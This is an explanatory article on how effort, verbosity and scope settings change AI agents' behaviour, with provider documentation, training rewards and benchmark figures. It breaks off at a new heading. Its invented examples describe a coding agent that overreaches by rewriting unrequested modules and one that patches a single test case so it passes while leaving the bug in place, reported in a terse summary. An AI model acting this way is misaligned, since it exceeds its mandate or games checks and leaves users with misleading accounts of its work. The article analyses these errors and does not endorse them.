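# User settings for effort, verbosity and scope as an alternative to one trained default in AI agents

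## What are effort, verbosity and scope settings, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as file editing, web search or a command line. Effort, verbosity and scope settings let people adjust how much an agent does and how much it writes. An effort setting is a request parameter or menu choice, such as low, medium or high, for how much work the model should put in. A verbosity setting is a parameter for requesting shorter or longer visible answers. Scope is the set of changes and actions that a request covers. People mostly set it with a scope instruction, which is text in the prompt that widens or narrows what the model may do beyond the literal request.

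These settings involve three parties. The provider is the company that trains and serves the model, the developer builds a product on it, and the user gives it tasks. One person can be both developer and user, such as a programmer who runs an agent from their own script. Two providers, OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the Claude models), document their controls in some detail.

### One request and two errors

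Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "fix this failing test". A test is a small program that checks whether other code works correctly, and this one fails because a function that reads dates mishandles one format. One agent repairs the function, then rewrites three neighbouring modules that handle dates similarly. The test passes, but the user has several hundred changed lines to read. Another agent adds a single line that makes the test pass for the one date it checks and leaves the faulty function unchanged.

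The rewrite is overreach, meaning work or actions that the user did not ask for or authorise. The one-line patch is truncated work, which stops short of what the user asked for, whether or not the agent admits it. Literal instruction following, where the agent does what the words of a request say without inferring further wishes, does not solve this problem, because on the most literal reading the patch did fix the failing test. Most people who send that request also want the cause fixed, so the agent has to infer what they want, and it can infer too much.

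An agent's trained default is how far it goes when nobody tells it how much to do, and it results from the provider's training. A large part of that default is persistence, or how long an agent continues a task before it stops, asks or reports back. Training that rewards an agent for continuing should reduce unfinished work, but it also risks more modules being rewritten unasked. Training that punishes unrequested changes risks more unfinished work. The provider has to choose a balance between these risks, and every user who doesn't specify how much the agent should do gets that same balance.

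Overreaching and truncated fixes waste different amounts of time for different users. In an invented example, Ann maintains a bank's payment system. She loses 60 minutes reviewing an overreaching fix but only 10 on a truncated one, because she spots it and sends it back. Ben is building a prototype alone and leaves his agent running overnight, so he loses 60 minutes to a truncated fix and 10 to an overreaching one. With a cautious default that overreaches on 5% of tasks and truncates 20%, Ann loses an average of 5 minutes a task (0.05 × 60 + 0.20 × 10) and Ben loses 12.5. With an ambitious default that reverses those rates, Ann loses 12.5 minutes and Ben loses 5. With a compromise that makes each error on 10% of tasks, both lose 7. No single default in this example gets both down to 5 minutes, but a setting would, provided that Ann and Ben each know which behavior suits them. That can change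 from one task to the next, and Ann may prefer the ambitious behavior for her weekend project.

OpenAI's descriptions of its own models suggest that the trained default has moved back and forth between proceeding and asking first. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) presented GPT-5 as more proactive than OpenAI's earlier models at completing ambitious tasks "without pausing for your go-ahead". A later developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model of the 2026 GPT-6 family, asks for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions. The guide warns that Astra may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

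OpenAI also reports in the same guide that Astra tests code thoroughly before it treats a task as complete, which on small tasks can mean broader tests than the task requires. Given the failing test, the same model might stop to ask which date formats matter and, once it has an answer, write ten new tests where one would do. Ann and Ben's agents differed only in how cautious or ambitious they were, but a real agent can stop too soon in one respect and do too much in another, and a single setting may not correct both. The guide is evidence that both errors occur, but OpenAI gives no rates for either.

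### How the three controls differ

Effort is the most uniform of the controls. A developer sends a level with the request, and the provider applies a default level if the request omits one. This default level differs from the trained default because a provider can change it without retraining the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done for some products. Anthropic's *Effort*, developer documentation that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI uses the same five names for GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default, and adds a level called "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra.

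The effort level changes the prompt that the model receives, and training determines how strongly the model responds to it. Models read and write in tokens, small units of text by which providers also bill, and Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter, max_tokens, cuts the model off at a given count. Anthropic's effort setting affects everything the model produces, including its reasoning, visible text and tool calls. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, Hallie (2026) writes that it also affects how many files the agent reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. The second of these effects is persistence, so a coding agent's effort level directly affects the failing-test problem.

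OpenAI provides a parameter for verbosity, while Anthropic has developers control it through the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the parameter as a way to "hint the model to be more or less expansive", with the values low, medium (the default) and high. The company advises developers to keep their prompts stable and change the parameter instead. Explicit instructions still override the parameter. If a user asks GPT-5 for a five-paragraph essay, OpenAI expects five paragraphs at every verbosity level, though their length may vary. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt, because changing the effort level has little or no reliable effect on the length of replies. In the example of the failing test, verbosity determines whether the user gets one line or a page about the repair, and is not meant to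 change the repair itself.

OpenAI gives developers sample prompts for setting an agent's scope. One instructs the agent to persist until the user's goal is complete, except where a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Another instructs it not to write tests for reversible, low-impact changes that merely mirror the code. A developer can use both at once to expand some parts of the agent's work and limit others, which a single setting can't do. A user can also set the scope in the request itself, for example "fix this failing test, and change nothing outside the date parser". This specifies the boundary more precisely than a setting like "medium", but somebody has to think of the boundary beforehand, and the model has to interpret the sentence as its writer meant it.

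Scope instructions can also come from several places. A developer may put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages, or in files such as AGENTS.md, which programmers keep beside their code for agents to read. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in such files than its predecessors, so unclear or conflicting guidance may make it pause early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit these instructions. A user who makes a short request about a failing test may therefore find the agent restricted by an instruction that a colleague wrote months ago.

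### Who can set them

The provider first decides which levels exist, how the model responds to each and which one applies by default. The developer then chooses a level for the product, writes the system prompt and decides whether to give users any choice. Someone using a customer-service agent or a coding tool built on the model may never see an effort level.

In the providers' own apps, users choose an effort level from a menu, within limits. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for the Claude apps, describes an effort menu next to the send button, with one level labeled "Default". Higher levels use up a subscriber's allowance sooner. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can remove levels for some employees or set the starting level for every new chat, although employees can still change it within a chat.

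ChatGPT ties the choice more closely to the subscription. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, Plus subscribers can select Medium and High, while Extra High requires a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. Free and Go users get none of these levels but can select an option called Think for harder questions. The top position on the slider, Pro, also switches to a different model, so the slider doesn't only set effort. Scope instructions take the most foresight but are the most widely available control, since anyone who can type a request can write one.

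### How the controls developed

OpenAI introduced an effort parameter, reasoning_effort, when it began to offer its o1 model to developers on 17 December 2024, two weeks after the model's release in ChatGPT. The o1 model worked through a problem in intermediate text before it answered, as reasoning models do, and the parameter controlled how long it spent on this.

Anthropic began with a switch for longer thinking and a numeric thinking budget, which *Claude's extended thinking* (24 February 2025) describes. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the switch, and developers got the budget. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said developers could tell the model to think "for no more than N tokens", for any N up to 128,000. The budget was a maximum, and Anthropic found that the model generally stopped short of it on a set of competition mathematics problems. A limit on thinking is a poor tool for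 the failing test because it doesn't limit how many files the agent edits afterwards.

OpenAI added the verbosity parameter with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The effort parameter was already nearly eight months old, and GPT-5 only added a new lowest value, "minimal", below low, medium and high. A thinking-time menu for ChatGPT users followed on 17 September 2025, according to Devicebase, a site that reposted OpenAI's release note. *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control*, in Tom's Guide, described a choice between Standard and Extended, with Light and Heavy reserved for Pro subscribers. The thinking time behind each label can change, as it did in January 2026, when OpenAI shortened Standard and Light.

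Anthropic introduced its effort parameter with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to its *Release notes*. On 28 May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8, it added an effort control to its chat app and to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The control was available on every plan and defaulted to high for that model. On 1 July, Enterprise administrators became able to control which levels were available. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's present range, which runs from Instant through Extra High with Pro above it, with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

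Through most of this history, providers offered the settings as a way to control time and money. "Different tasks call for different tradeoffs", Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, referring to the tradeoff between minimising time and spending and maximising capability. As evidence, it reported that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, with 76% fewer output tokens. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, presented the effort choice as an answer to business customers' worries about expensive AI bills, although the parameter had existed for eight months. Overreach and truncated work are almost incidental to this account. A developer who lowers the effort level to save money may also change how far the agent goes, but only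 scope instructions address that directly.

### Resolution or transfer of responsibility

A provider that trains an agent against one error risks more of the other, and users disagree about which error is worse. One answer is to let users choose through settings. Ann runs her agent at low effort with a strict scope instruction, Ben runs his at high effort with a broad one, and the provider no longer has to choose for both. For this to work, the settings have to affect the errors the agent makes, not just what it costs to run, and people have to judge what a task needs before they see the result.

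Anthropic's guidance offers mixed evidence on the first condition. At lower effort levels, Claude Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked for, which is what Ann wants. At low effort in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check, which is how Ben loses his night. These are a vendor's remarks about two different models, and they come without measurements. If both effects occur in the same model, the effort setting lets users choose a point on the existing tradeoff but doesn't improve the tradeoff.

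The other answer is that settings shift responsibility from the provider to whoever selected the level. The agent still patches one line or rewrites three modules, but the provider can now point out that somebody chose the level it worked at. How fair that is depends on who chose. A programmer who set the level to low for a difficult repair made much more of a choice than an employee who started from an administrator's preset or a customer whose coding tool has a hidden, fixed level. Both answers may be partly right, since a setting could serve Ann well and leave Ben responsible for a level whose effects he couldn't have known.

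## How does an effort setting change what a model does?

An effort level is part of the prompt, and the model is trained to work more or less thoroughly depending on the level.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ann sends the failing test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at low effort. As Hallie describes it, Claude Code combines Ann's message with the system prompt, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, any files already in use and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It sends all of this to Anthropic in one request, together with the effort level. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, the level then becomes part of the prompt.

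An effort setting changes only the text that the model works from. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, stay the same at every effort level. The model writes its reply by repeatedly calculating these probabilities, picking a likely token and adding it to the text. A sentence such as "check your work carefully" also works by changing this text, but Anthropic has trained the model specifically on what each effort level should mean.

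Some of the tokens are thinking and some are text for Ann. Others form tool calls, which are short structured blocks that name a tool, such as Read or Edit, and what to use it on. Claude Code carries out each call and gives the model the result. Once the model has opened the faulty date parser, its next tokens might begin an edit or a call to read another module that uses the parser. After the edit, it might run one test, run all of them or write its closing summary. A higher effort level makes the extra reading and testing more likely at each of these points, and the differences add up over a long task.

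Hallie says that the effort level sets how thorough and certain Claude has to be before it considers a task done, and that at low effort Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it. Anthropic's effort documentation states that lower levels tend to produce fewer tool calls, with several operations combined into one, and that Claude starts work without first explaining its plan. At higher levels it may explain its plan, summarise its changes in detail and write fuller comments in the code. Ann's low-effort agent might therefore ask her a question sooner and edit a file without warning.

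A diagram in Hallie's article shows the same prompt using roughly seven times as many tokens at the higher of two effort levels. The diagram is an illustration, and Hallie doesn't name the task or the model. The ratio could be very different for a one-line repair or a week-long migration.

High effort doesn't require the model to do a fixed amount of work. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan with three hypotheses, where the first check finds the bug and Claude skips the other two. Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective, but its documentation warns that Claude Opus 4.7 can still overthink some simpler tasks at max effort.

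Anthropic's effort setting affects more than thinking, which can surprise developers used to other providers. *Caution*, a post by Mühlbacher (2026) for the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes running Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort on a test of web research. The model seemed to ignore the system prompt's instruction to reason thoroughly. At medium effort, it followed the instructions on when and how to do research. Mühlbacher had expected the level to limit only thinking, as he understood the equivalent OpenAI and Google settings to do. He gives no counts and tested one model, but the case suggests that a low effort level can override a written request for more work.

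OpenAI describes its setting more narrowly in its guide to reasoning models, as guidance on "how much to think". In practice the difference may be smaller, since a model that thinks longer about a task can also decide to open another file. The setting can have a large effect on an agent's results. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on large business data tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's mean score doubled from 24.6 at low effort to 49.5 at extra-high.

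### Budgets and hard caps

Effort is easy to confuse with three other controls that also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. All four can leave Ann with an unfinished repair, but in different ways, and some make the unfinished work much easier to notice.

An effort setting influences how the model behaves, so it can't guarantee that a task stays under a given cost. When low effort leaves a task unfinished, the model has treated it as done too early. The reply ends normally and may even sound confident, so neither the user nor their software gets a warning.

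A thinking-token budget limits only the reasoning that comes before an answer or between actions. Some models track their own token use. *HRBench* (2026), a study of when models should switch their thinking on and off, gives a prompt for Seed-OSS with a sample note in which the model records that it has used 200 tokens and has 800 left. Other systems enforce the limit from outside. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (summer 2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 stops reasoning at the chosen threshold, receives an instruction to stop thinking and goes on to its final answer. A complete-looking answer may therefore rest on unfinished reasoning. Anthropic has moved away from the thinking budgets it introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer tries to set one.

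An advisory task budget covers everything the agent generates during a task, including its tool calls, but the agent can exceed it. *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026), a post on a technical blog, describes Anthropic's version, which tells the model how many tokens it has for the whole task, with a minimum of 20,000. Hallie says Claude has learned to wrap up its work as it approaches the limit. It may not finish the task, but it has a chance to complete the current edit and report what remains.

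A hard output cap, such as Anthropic's max_tokens or OpenAI's max_output_tokens, can stop the model in the middle of a sentence or a tool call. Both caps count thinking as well as visible text. If the model reaches the cap before writing anything visible, the developer pays for reasoning and receives no answer. OpenAI marks a response that reaches the cap as "incomplete" and gives the reason, so a program can detect the problem and try again. OpenAI recommends that developers who are new to its reasoning models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per response for that model.

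Of the four controls, only the hard cap sets a firm limit, and it applies to each response separately. An agent that makes fifty requests during a task can generate up to fifty times the cap. The cap is also the crudest control, but the truncation it causes is the easiest for software to detect. When a low effort level makes an agent stop early, a person has to notice, or at least a test that the agent didn't write has to catch it.

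Some early stops are unrelated to these controls. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI asks developers to label the agent's progress updates separately from its final answers, because an unlabeled update can be mistaken for the final answer. An agent could then appear to have stopped when it had only described its next step.

### How a provider can train effort levels

Providers train these behaviors largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. To teach effort levels, the provider includes the level in the prompt and makes the score depend on it.

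Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published a simple version with all of its details. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. They then scored each attempt with this formula:

r = 𝕀(y = y_gold) − α · |n_gold − n_y|

Here r is the reward, y is the model's answer and y_gold is the correct one. 𝕀(y = y_gold) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The requested length in tokens is n_gold, and the length the model produced is n_y. The vertical bars mean that overshooting and undershooting count equally. The constant α sets how much the reward falls for each token of error, and Aggarwal and Welleck fixed it at 0.0003.

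Suppose a model gets a problem right 50% of the time if it stops after 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time if it continues to 2,000. If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, stopping there earns an average reward of 0.50. Continuing earns 0.70 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.40, so training favors stopping, even though continuing would produce correct answers more often. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens, stopping at 1,000 earns 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and continuing earns 0.70. The model therefore learns to stop early on this problem when asked for 1,000 tokens and to continue when asked for 2,000.

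At this value of α, missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by the same amount as a 30-percentage-point drop in accuracy. If the longer attempt succeeded 90% of the time, its average reward would be 0.60, enough to justify the overrun. The requested length is therefore a soft target, and the person who chooses α decides how strictly the model is held to it.

The formula also rewards padding. If the target is 3,000 tokens and a model is certain to solve an easy problem in 800, it earns 0.34 for stopping at 800 and 1 for padding its answer to 3,000. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledged this effect and trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the target as a maximum. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and shorter correct answers earn up to 1. The reward falls gradually to 0 for longer correct answers, and wrong answers earn nothing. L1-Max matched the accuracy of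 a comparable model without length control, while the exact-length version scored about one percentage point lower.

Both versions were small models with 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned to control their length fairly well. Their average length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics problems, and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. Because these are averages, long and short replies partly cancel out, and a single reply can miss by more. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, an earlier method that controls length from outside by cutting off reasoning or inserting the word "Wait". Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the difference partly to S1 breaking off in the middle of a thought. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to work within a limit, but they come from problems with one correct answer and no files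 to edit.

Developers have also applied the method to larger models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model from the Korean company Naver for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward. The limits ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A provider can replace these numbers with named levels. Raschka describes two main ways to train a model to follow them. One is to penalize each token more heavily during reinforcement learning when the prompt contains the label "low" than when it contains "high". The other is to train the model on example answers of the desired length for each label. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses the first method, with a number between 0 and 1 instead of names. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines the two, and its examples of medium effort came from an OpenAI model running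 at medium effort.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a three-level effort setting that was built by training nine specialist models and combining them into one, according to Raschka's summary of its technical report. For general tasks, general agents and coding agents separately, the developers first trained a model for maximum effort with a generous token budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. On simple tasks with a checkable answer, a response that exceeded its budget scored −1, while a wrong answer scored 0.

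### What providers have published

OpenAI's most open account of an effort setting is for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI trained them to support low, medium and high reasoning levels, which a developer selects by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. Raising the level increases the average length of the model's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward or training examples that produced this behavior.

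The card does give scores at each level. The larger model solved 47.9% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified at low effort, 52.6% at medium and 62.4% at high. On a set of competition mathematics problems without tools, its score rose from 50.4% at low effort to 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%, presumably because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Higher effort sometimes lowered the score. In a simulated airline's customer service, the smaller model scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high.

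The number of reasoning tokens a model uses at a given effort level depends heavily on the task. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss model used more than 20,000 per problem on competition mathematics. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of bias in model answers, recorded averages of 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low for the larger model. The median at low was zero, so at least half of those replies contained no reasoning. A model set to low effort is instructed to reason less, but the amount it does can still range from thousands of tokens to none.

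Much less is public about the closed models that most people use. Raschka notes that OpenAI hasn't shared how its effort settings work, and can only presume that they resemble those of gpt-oss. Hallie confirms that Anthropic trained Claude to behave differently at each level, but neither the article nor the effort documentation gives the reward, the training data or how heavily training penalized each token. To choose a setting, Ann and Ben would need to know how many files a model typically reads at each level, how many checks it skips and how often it returns with a question, but neither company's documentation gives these figures.

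### Several defaults instead of one

A setting with five levels selects among five trained behaviors. Ann can choose the level, but the provider's training determines how far the model goes at that level before it stops, what it verifies and when it asks. The effort setting therefore replaces one trained default with several, and the provider has to choose the balance in each. Inkling's continuous scale offers many more positions, but they vary along only one dimension, which its developers set in training.

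Ann can steer the model with an effort level much as she does with a written instruction, since both reach the model as text. But she knows what her own sentence means, whereas only the provider's training defines "medium", and the provider can change that definition with the next model.

More defaults are still useful if two of the levels match the cautious and ambitious agents that Ann and Ben want, but there is no particular reason to expect this from the published training methods. The L1 formula scores only an answer's correctness and length, so an agent that made unrequested changes to three modules would still earn full marks if it passed the test and met its token target. Providers may well use other rewards that discourage such rewriting, but then those rewards, more than the effort level, determine how far the agent overreaches.

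Each effort level also changes several behaviors at once. Ann wants small edits and careful checks, because a mistake in a payment system is expensive. Low effort may give her smaller edits, but it also reduces checking. High effort gives her the checks, but the model does more of everything else too. To get both small edits and careful checks, she has to ask for them in words and hope that the model gives her instructions enough weight at the level she has chosen. Opus 4.6 apparently failed to do this for Mühlbacher.

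### Levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The OpenAI and Anthropic entries below follow the companies' documentation as of October and November 2026. The Google entry lists the levels at which *Argo-Bench* ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, and the setting's name and purpose come from Mühlbacher's account of Gemini models in March.

| Provider | Setting | Levels | Described purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
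| OpenAI | reasoning.effort | low, medium, high, xhigh and max on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra adds none. Default on Sol and Terra: medium | How much the model thinks |
| Anthropic | effort | low, medium, high, xhigh and max on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Default: medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, high on the others | All output, including thinking, tool calls and text |
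| Google | thinking_level | low, medium and high on Gemini 3.8 Flash | How much the model thinks |

The effort levels Google accepts for the same model have also differed between interfaces. In *reasoning_effort*, a January 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the documentation for Gemini 3 Flash listed "minimal" as a level. The user said that Google's servers rejected "minimal" when requested through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and listed high, medium, low and none as the valid choices.

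OpenAI has a separate option called pro mode, which makes a model do more work on a difficult request at the same effort level. A developer can run pro mode at medium effort, for instance, so two people who use the same OpenAI model at the same level may be asking for different amounts of work.

Models that share names for effort levels can treat those levels differently. Argo-Bench found that several models accept one level but run at another. Kimi K3 runs medium as high, and GLM 5.3 Flash runs both low and medium as high, so selecting low on GLM saves no money. Higher levels also didn't always improve scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, while GPT-6 Astra improved at every step, from 33.3 at low to 51.8 at extra-high.

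### Changing the level during a conversation

A long task may need different effort levels at different stages. Ann might want low effort while the agent finds the faulty function and high effort while it repairs the code. Until recently, changing the level mid-task could be expensive because the level is part of the prompt.

Providers store the processed beginning of a conversation in a prompt cache so the model doesn't have to reread it for every reply. The stored text has to match the new request exactly. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, explains that the effort setting comes before the user's content in the prompt. Changing the setting therefore means that the cached text after it can't be reused. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra, reading a 200,000-token conversation costs $0.20 from the cache and $2 without it,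 before any charge for storing it again.

Both companies now let developers avoid this by leaving the original level in place and adding the new one later in the conversation, so the earlier text stays the same. Anthropic introduced this as a beta feature with Claude Fable 5.1 and now supports it on models including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI offers it on GPT-6 and later models through an item called configuration_update, which applies to every later response until another update replaces it. OpenAI's version works only when a single agent runs in standard mode.

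In OpenAI's version, the effort field in each response shows the level set in the original request, so it still shows low after an update from low to high. A developer who later investigates why an agent rewrote three modules could wrongly conclude from the responses that it was running at low effort, unless the developer had also saved the updates.

Someone also has to decide when to change the level. Ann could do so when the agent reports that it has found the bug, if she is watching. Ben is asleep while his agent works, so his developer tools would have to make the change. Raschka hopes for more automatic selection, with a cheap model choosing the level and the user free to override it. OpenAI tried something similar with an Auto mode for GPT-5, but Raschka considers it "more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the menu.

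## Can answer length be set separately from the amount of work?

Ann wants careful checks on her payment system but doesn't want to read two pages about them. A high effort setting should produce more checks, but whether it also produces longer replies depends on the provider and the model.

### OpenAI's separate parameter

According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, effort controls how much the model thinks and how readily it calls tools, while verbosity influences the length of its output. A user can therefore ask for high effort and low verbosity in the same request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still lists medium verbosity as the default.

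According to OpenAI's *Deployment checklist*, lower verbosity makes prose answers compact, and higher verbosity adds explanation, context and structure. For code, the medium and high settings tend to produce longer, better organised output, while low keeps it minimal. Low verbosity also saves time because the model writes fewer tokens.

The GPT-6 models still support the verbosity parameter. The November 2026 version of the checklist covers the GPT-6 family and includes a sample request that sets verbosity to low on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's separate guide to the family doesn't discuss verbosity or list it among the parameters that developers have to remove. Astra tends to give detailed replies with many lists and tables, and the guide offers sample prompts for changing that.

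OpenAI advises developers to set the usual level of detail with the verbosity parameter and to put task-specific requirements, such as "under 400 words", in the prompt, because an explicit length in the prompt overrides the parameter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, so a "Be concise" instruction written for GPT-5.5 can make GPT-5.6's answers too brief.

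### How much difference the parameter makes

OpenAI published a small demonstration when it introduced the verbosity parameter. It ran two requests on GPT-5 mini, once each at every verbosity level, and counted the output tokens. The line counts for the poem come from the printed outputs.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poem about a boy and his first dog: tokens | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
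| The same poem: lines | 16 | 49 | 74 |
| Python program that sorts a million random numbers: tokens | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

Going from low to high verbosity made the poem more than four times as long in lines but only slightly more than doubled its token count. OpenAI's output counts include hidden thinking, so thinking probably accounted for much of each total and changed less than the poem did. The low-verbosity program also suggests this, since its 14 lines of code can't account for 575 tokens. This is roughly what Ann would want from a length control, because it shortens the answer without reducing the thinking much.

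The verbosity setting also changed what the program did. At low verbosity, GPT-5 mini wrote a script that sorts the numbers and reports how long that took. At medium, it added a check that the result is in order. At high, it added command-line options, a second sorting method and an error message for a missing library. When someone asks for a program, the program is both the answer and the work, so a setting for the length of the answer also affects how much the model builds. Ann might wish she had the check at low verbosity and have no use for the second sorting method at high.

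Six responses are too few to support OpenAI's conclusion that the verbosity parameter reliably scales length and depth while preserving correctness and reasoning quality. With one response per level, nobody can separate the parameter's effect from ordinary variation between runs, and OpenAI didn't score the answers for quality. The model also had no tools, so the demonstration doesn't show whether low verbosity shortens the code that an agent writes into a project's files.

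A verbosity level such as "low" also doesn't specify a length to test against. Aggarwal and Welleck could compare their models' output with a requested number of tokens, but a test of verbosity can only compare the levels with each other, and users can disagree about whether a setting works at all.

Users on OpenAI's developer forum have given conflicting accounts of whether verbosity can be set separately from effort. In the thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one developer reported that GPT-5.1 behaved as if verbosity were medium when they had set it to low and switched reasoning off. Someone replied that the setting worked consistently and independently of effort. They quoted what they presented as text that OpenAI adds to the prompt, which sets verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with low at 1, medium at 2 and high at 5. These claims are unverified. If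 the numbers are right, low and medium are so close that a developer could easily see no difference between them, even when the setting works as intended.

### Anthropic's two statements about effort

Anthropic says generally that effort affects all output, including text. This seems to conflict with its warnings that effort has little reliable effect on reply length in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

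Both can be true, because the general statement is about which parts of the output effort can influence, and the warnings are about how much it changes one of them. An effort level is part of the prompt, so it can influence every later token, but one model may have learned to respond to "low" mainly by thinking less, and another by writing less as well.

The effect of effort on length also depends on whether one counts the text of a whole task or of a single reply. Suppose an agent at high effort writes 20 progress updates of 40 tokens each and a final message of 300 tokens. At low effort, it makes fewer tool calls and so writes only five updates. The total visible text falls from 1,100 tokens to 500, but the final message is still 300 tokens long.

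In the Opus 5 entry, Anthropic writes that effort controls "thinking volume, not visible response length". In a general passage of the same document, which covers 17 models, it writes that low effort tends to produce terse confirmations after tool use and that high effort may produce detailed summaries of changes. Taken strictly, these can't both describe Opus 5. The Opus 5 sentence also can't be a complete description of effort, since the model can run with thinking switched off at high effort and below, and Anthropic says effort works without thinking. The sentence is probably a practical warning that developers shouldn't use effort to control the length of replies on this model. Because the entry is specific to Opus 5, it is a better guide to that model than the general passage.

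According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model's default replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models. A user who lowers the effort level to shorten them may get less thinking and fewer checks but just as much to read. Anthropic advises adding a short request for concise replies to the prompt, with a reminder near the end if the system prompt is long.

The two companies' approaches are therefore more similar than they appear, because both rely on written instructions for a specific length. OpenAI's parameter adds a default that a developer can change without editing the prompt, which is convenient when the same prompt is used for both a phone app and detailed reports.

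### Four kinds of length

A user who calls an agent "too verbose" may mean any of four kinds of text, each with its own control.

| Kind of text | Main control at OpenAI | Main control at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden thinking | Effort | Effort |
| Progress updates | Prompt | Prompt |
| Final message | Verbosity, with specific lengths in the prompt | Prompt |
| Files written to disk | Prompt | Prompt |

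Users mostly experience hidden thinking as waiting time and cost. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests that the agent start longer tasks with one or two sentences that acknowledge the request and state its first step. This added text can make the agent seem more responsive during a long wait without reducing how much it thinks.

Progress updates can be too frequent or too rare. Anthropic says Opus 5 readily announces what it is about to do, and suggests limiting updates to important findings and changes of direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* has a similar sample prompt, which asks for at least one concrete result in every update and tells the model not to narrate routine steps such as reading a file. Updates can be too rare when an old prompt tells the model to save all findings for the final response. Developers wrote such instructions for earlier, more talkative models. *Claude Fable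 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of an Anthropic prompting guide, advises finding and removing them before asking for more updates.

A user who asks only for brief replies may get two sentences in the chat and a ten-page report in a folder, so the length of files needs to be addressed separately. Reports and summaries that Opus 5 saves to disk are often longer than those from earlier models, and Anthropic offers a separate instruction for these files that rules out filler sections and redundant summaries.

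The final message can reveal little about the work, as two invented runs of the failing-test request illustrate. In Ben's run, the agent thinks for 9,000 tokens, rewrites 640 lines across 14 files and finishes with "Fixed the date test. All tests pass." In Ann's run, the agent thinks for 300 tokens and makes only the one-line patch, then writes 500 words about date formats, time zones and four ways to organise a parser.

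Anyone who read only the final messages would think that Ann's agent had done more. A low verbosity setting could have cut her message to a sentence, but the one-line patch would have been the same. With high verbosity, Ben's agent might have told him about the other 13 files, but only after changing them. Ann and Ben each have to read the changes to judge the run, which takes Ben much longer.

### What a short message can leave out

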